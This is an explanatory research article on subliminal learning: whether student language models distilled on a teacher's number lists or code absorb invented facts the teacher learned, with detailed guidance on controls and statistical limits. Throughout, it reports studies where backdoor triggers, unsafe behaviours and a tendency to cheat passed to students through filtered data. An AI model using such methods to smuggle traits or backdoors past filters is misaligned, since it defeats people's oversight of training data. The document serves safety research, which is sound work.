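As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have run the whole design, in which a teacher learns invented facts about the world from documents, a student trains on numbers or code the teacher generates, and the experimenter measures the student's recall of those facts. No published runs seem to have used invented biographies, passphrases stored in the teacher's weights or hazardous knowledge either. Researchers have tested most parts of the design separately.

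| Experiment | Teacher held arbitrary information | In its weights | Learned from documents | Carrier data unrelated to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels (Behrens and Zdeborová) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Random tables (Tang and Yang) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Passwords | Yes | No | No | Mostly |
| Exam answers (Mansurov and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Favourite animal (Tang and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

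Dubiński and colleagues' random-network experiment differs from a full test because it uses no documents and involves a skill rather than a list of facts. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) used documents to implant tendencies in a teacher. It found that students trained on the teacher's ordinary chat answers could describe those tendencies, but much less so when their base model differed from the teacher's.

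Tang and colleagues used documents to teach a preference, and the students learned from the teacher's probabilities on web text. For their number-list experiments, they trained the teachers on short prompts about favourite animals, so that study did not combine documents with numbers either. Their results do suggest that what passes depends closely on what the documents state. Transfer fell steadily as the researchers removed the sentences about people loving bears from more of the documents, and it became negligible once they had removed them all. A few hundred different carrier texts, each used many times, gave about 90% of the transfer from 20,000 texts, though a hundred separate facts would probably need far more.

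An experimenter could connect the random-label result to the full design by training four students from the same teacher on data less and less like the test questions. The first would train on the teacher's probabilities over the 16 cities for 80 of the people, the second on its answers to other questions about those people, the third on everyday requests and the fourth on number lists. All four would then answer questions about the remaining 20 people. With only 20 people, guessing would produce one or two correct answers, so a real run would need several hundred. The step at which recall disappears would show how closely the training data has to resemble the question.

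## What a failure to find transfer shows

Suppose an experimenter runs the design with number lists, and the student places six of the 100 invented people in the right city, about as many as it would by guessing. This might mean that facts can't pass through unrelated data, but a fault at almost any stage of the pipeline would produce the same score. The table lists the checks in pipeline order. The first check that fails explains the null result, and the experimenter has to fix that stage before the later checks are much use.

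| Check | What a failed check means |
|---|---|
| The teacher names the cities when asked in new wording | The teacher had little to pass on |
| Teachers with different answer keys give different probabilities on the carrier requests | Learning the facts did not change the carrier data |
| That difference remains after filtering and masking | The filter removed the signal |
| A student trained on the teacher's probabilities also scores at chance | Sampled text carried too little |
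| A preference in the same teacher reaches the student, and the same settings let a student learn cities from the teacher's direct answers | The student's settings blocked transfer |
| The right city is no more probable than the swapped one, in several forms of question | The recall test was too coarse |
| All of the above hold | The facts did not pass in this setup, up to a limit that can be stated in bits |

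### Faults in the teacher and its data

A null result can be meaningless if the teacher learned the trait only weakly. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, a 2026 paper, students trained on filtered data from unsafe teachers took unsafe actions more often, by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. A teacher trained to be unsafe only after a trigger did not pass on that rule, but it had learned the rule only weakly, so the result doesn't show whether a well-learned rule would have passed to students. The French rule did pass to students, from teachers that followed it about 95% of the time.

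A teacher can also know all 100 cities and still write the same numbers as before. To check for this, the experimenter takes lists written by teacher A and computes, for each token, the base-2 log of the ratio of its probability under teacher A to its probability under teacher B. The average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two teachers, in bits per token. Multiplied by the number of tokens and averaged over several pairs of teachers with independently drawn keys, it gives an upper limit on how much a student can learn about a key from the text, however the student is trained.

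The upper limit on what a student can learn from the outputs can be very low. Suppose the only effect of learning a key is to raise the teacher's probability of writing 431 from 0.0010 to 0.0011. Each number then carries about seven millionths of a bit, so the standard dataset of at most 100,000 numbers carries at most about 0.7 bits. A student can't learn 400 bits about home cities from that, or even the 4 bits for one person.

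Two teachers trained on the same key with different random seeds will differ a little, so the experimenter should also measure that difference. If teachers with different keys differ no more than teachers with the same key, the facts have left no detectable trace. Repeating the measurement on the filtered rows and the masked probabilities shows how much the filter removed. When the outputs are prose, the filter may have removed some leaked meaning, so a drop there doesn't mean the filter was too strict.

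An easier first check is to see how much the first number varies across the teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues followed Pythia models through pretraining and found that a preference for dogs passed to the student better as the teacher's first numbers became less varied.

The student may fail to learn a signal even when the carrier data contains it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method that recovers an approximation of the teacher's system prompt from the data. It worked even on datasets that hardly changed the student, including those for two Llama 3 students. The paper suggests that fine-tuning often fails to recover and express a prompt that the data encodes. The prompts were about animals, and a key with 100 random entries would be far harder to recover.

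### Faults in the student and the test

In the random-network experiment, the student trained on sampled text learned only the answer format. If Dubiński and colleagues had run only that version, they would have wrongly reported that the skill doesn't transfer.

Their French rule first appeared in a text-trained student's answers after about 3.4 million examples, so an experiment that stopped at three million would have found no transfer. Mansurov and colleagues conclude that sampled outputs did not transmit their refusal backdoor at all, but they used 3,000 examples per student, roughly a thousandth as many. Quantity matters for preferences too. Amjith and colleagues measured how far students' representations of images shifted towards the teacher's favourite, and the shift grew from 0.81% with 10,000 number lists to 5.44% with 100,000.

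The student's settings can block transfer even when the data is good. The French rule barely passed to the student when LoRA covered all the layers at rank 8, and raising the student's rank to 32 on the same data did not help. Transfer also depends on the type of output that carries it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) passed animal preferences through eight new fine-tuning tasks, but the effect was stronger in some than in others. Failure to find transfer through number lists is therefore weak evidence about transfer through code or everyday answers.

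A strict scoring rule can hide a large effect. Mansurov and colleagues first counted a refusal only if it contained the exact sentence they had taught the teacher. By that rule every student scored 0.0%, including one that a language-model judge later found had refused 85.5% of the time in different words. Sampling can also hide an effect, because the usual settings never pick a token outside the model's most likely few. In a fully fine-tuned student trained on 500,000 number lists, the probability of "cat" rose smoothly from the start, while the share of sampled answers naming a cat stayed near zero for about a thousand steps.

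The form of the question can also affect whether the experimenter finds transfer. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models learned the capitals of places from plain statements but often couldn't retrieve them when asked in forms they hadn't practised. Practising those forms on other facts helped, even when those facts were wrong. The experimenter should therefore ask each student in several forms, such as a question, a list and an unfinished statement, and check that the teacher can answer in each.

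### What a successful preference adds

Implanting a preference in the same teacher as a positive control makes a null result on facts much more informative. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an experimenter thinks there is a 30% chance that facts can transfer, and that a working pipeline would detect the transfer 80% of the time if they can. Preferences for many animals fail to transfer, so without the control the pipeline might have only a 50% chance of working. The chance of a null result is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% if facts can transfer and 100% if they can't, so a null result should lower the experimenter's 30% only to about 20%.

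If the preference passed to the student in the same run, the pipeline worked. The chance of a null result if facts can pass is then 20%, so the experimenter's estimate that they can should fall from 30% to about 8%. If the preference also failed to pass, the pipeline probably didn't work. A null result on facts was then nearly certain whether or not facts can pass, so the estimate should stay close to 30%, and the experimenter should change the settings and try again. If the preference did pass when it was implanted alone, the fact documents may have weakened it, and a smaller fact corpus would be worth trying.

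The 8% estimate is too low, though, because a pipeline can work for one kind of content and fail for another, as Tang and Yang found with skills and facts. In one example, the student set out every step of a calculation correctly but wrote 0135 instead of 8135, the value in the table it was supposed to know. The weight changes for facts and for the skill were also nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities between 0.004 and 0.046. If the experimenter thinks there is a 70% chance that settings that pass on a preference can also pass on facts, the estimate falls only to about 16%.

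A control that uses facts closes most of this gap. The experimenter invents some extra people, teaches the teacher their cities, and trains a separate student on the teacher's answers to direct questions about them, using the same objective and LoRA settings as for the number-list student. If the separate student can't recall the cities, the training setup is preventing it from learning facts, and the number-list student couldn't have learned them either.

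### How much transfer a null rules out

For six correct answers out of 100, the exact 95% confidence interval is 2.2% to 12.6%. A student that has learned a share k of the people's cities and guesses the rest gets a share k + (1 − k)/16 right on average. This equals 12.6% when k is about 6.8%, so the result rules out a student that has learned more than about seven of the cities, or 27 of the 400 bits.

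A failure to find transfer doesn't rule out a small gain spread over all the people. A student that gave every correct city a probability of 12.6%, instead of 6.25%, would have gained about 1 bit per person, or about 100 bits in total, which is a quarter of everything the teacher learned. If the student answered by sampling from its probabilities, its score would still be barely consistent with the result.

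Repeating the experiment narrows the interval. If five students, each with its own teacher and key, get 30 out of 500 right between them, the interval is about 4% to 8.5%. The limit falls to roughly two known people per student, or to about 43 bits if the gain is spread evenly. Pooling the answers assumes that the students pick up facts about equally well, which is often not the case.

The probability measure does much better. Suppose the experimenter trains five pairs of students on the swapped keys and computes the gain per fact for each pair, as described earlier. The results are 0.02, −0.01, 0.03, 0.00 and −0.02 bits. Their mean is 0.004 and their standard deviation is 0.021. With five values, the one-sided 95% limit is

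upper limit = mean + 2.13 × standard deviation / √5 = 0.004 + 2.13 × 0.0093 ≈ 0.024 bits per fact

Over 100 facts, that is 2.4 bits, or 0.6% of the 400 bits. Training on numbers would produce a spread like this if it randomly shifted each person's log-probability difference between the two cities by about 0.3 bits. Averaging over 400 people instead of 100 would then halve the spread, so adding people is an easy way to tighten the limit.

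An experimenter could report that in Qwen2.5-7B, with rank-8 LoRA and 100,000 number lists, students gained less than 0.024 of a possible 4 bits per fact, with 95% confidence. The settings belong in the sentence because the limit may not hold for other models or larger datasets. The limit also covers only what the student reveals in its answers, so a fact stored in the weights that none of the questions elicits would count as zero.

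### Results that look like transfer

A positive result needs as much scrutiny as a null. Leaked meaning is the most serious problem because the swapped design can't detect it. If teacher A's output openly states where six people live, student A will do better on key A, just as it would if the facts had passed subliminally. Gisler and colleagues say they can't fully rule out subtle differences in meaning even in their filtered paraphrases.

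The pattern of gains across people can help distinguish leaked facts from a subliminal signal. Six leaked facts would produce about 12 correct answers, with gains of up to 4 bits for six people and none for the other 94. A subliminal signal would more likely produce small gains for many people. If a few people account for the whole gain, the experimenter should search the carrier data for anything related to them.

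Training can also make the student more likely to name the topic whatever the question. The reader who reran the owl experiment asked the student for its *least* favourite animal and found that "owl" had a probability of about 1%, whereas it was not among the original model's 20 most likely answers. The probability of "owl" also rose to about 1.5% when the reader asked for any three-letter word. Part of the student's apparent preference for owls was therefore a general tendency to say "owl".

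A student that has only narrowed its guesses is harder to spot. Zhao and Zhong found related traits rising together in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, so a student may learn only the general area of an answer. Suppose an experimenter lets a language model assign the cities, and it puts 60 of the 100 people in the four southern European ones. A student that has picked up only a leaning towards southern Europe, and guesses evenly among those four cities, would get about 15 people right. That looks like strong evidence of recall, but the same student would get only about six right if the cities had been drawn at random.

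A student that learns each person's region but not their city has still picked up information. With four regions of four cities each, knowing everyone's region provides 2 bits per person, or 200 bits in all. The experimenter should score regions as well as cities to detect this, and report it as partial transfer.

### The relearning test

A student might hold a trace of the facts that is too weak for any question to bring out. Such a trace could be detected by training the student on the teacher's original documents and checking whether it learns them faster than a control student. The one-step guarantee gives some reason to expect a head start, since imitating the teacher should slightly lower the student's loss on those documents.

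A student may learn faster without having learned who lives where, either because it has become more used to stories about home towns or because training on number lists left its weights easier to change. The swapped keys control for both possibilities. The experimenter copies students A and B, trains one copy of each on key A's documents and another on key B's, and tracks the probability of the right city after every few steps. If the students hold traces of their teachers' keys, each should learn its own teacher's documents faster than the other student does.

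The relearning test may be no more sensitive than the probability measure. If each training step moves both students towards the right answer by the same amount, the head start stays the same, and the experimenter could have measured it before any relearning. The test is most useful if the student has stored something it can't retrieve.

In that case, a cleaner version is to teach each student the cities of 50 people, using the same forms of question as the test, and then ask about the other 50. Because the cities are random, the first 50 can't help a student guess the rest, so any accuracy above chance must come from the carrier data. The retrieval study suggests that this could work. Practice with forms of request, at a level of 5%, raised retrieval of other facts to 0.381, compared with 0.003 for the same amount of extra plain statements.

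As of early December 2026, no published transfer study appears to have run either version. Both would take little compute, since the students already exist and the extra training is short.

### Do nulls mean that only dispositions cross?

The best argument that they do starts from which traits have passed. Preferences and a tendency to cheat pass fairly easily, and the base model could already show both. Arbitrary links have mostly failed to pass. The passwords and the link between "mango" and owls did not pass, and the refusal trigger did not pass through text. The steering-vector account predicts this pattern.

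Direct distillation also supports the argument. Tang and Yang's students rarely recalled the new tables, although they had practised on questions about them. Drawing 32 answers to each question and accepting any correct one raised the score only from 13.12% to 15.74%, so the students mostly didn't have correct answers that further sampling could find. If facts are this hard to pass on through questions about them, passing them on through number lists looks hopeless. On this view, we should expect preferences to transfer when facts do not, and each new result of this kind makes the rule more credible.

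The null results are weak evidence against transfer because each has a likely cause in the table above. The passwords were in a prompt that may have barely changed the teacher's output. The "mango" teacher had not learned a clean rule, and the write-up reports only how often students said "owl", not how probable the word was. The refusal trigger had 3,000 examples, which may have been too few. Tang and Yang's low score came largely from the training objective.

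Some arbitrary information has also passed from teacher to student. The random-network students learned something the base model could not have known, which refutes the strict claim that only dispositions pass.

Facts and dispositions also probably do not differ in kind here. "Answer in French after a female name" and "answer Lisbon after Judith Parrow" both link a cue to a response. The French rule needs only one link, while the home cities need 100 separate ones. That makes the cities much harder to pass on, but it suggests that the obstacle is the amount of information, which more data might overcome.

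It is more plausible that number lists, in the quantities researchers normally use, pass on almost nothing about a long list of arbitrary facts. Null results at a single data size can't show whether more data would produce transfer. If the limit on the gain is 0.024 bits per fact at 100,000 lists, and the gain grows in proportion to the data, a student could still reach the full 4 bits at about 17 million lists. The experimenter should therefore measure the gain at several sizes. If it stayed at zero from 10,000 lists to several million while the same students' preference for cats rose to its maximum, that would be much better evidence that facts don't transfer than any number of null results from small datasets.
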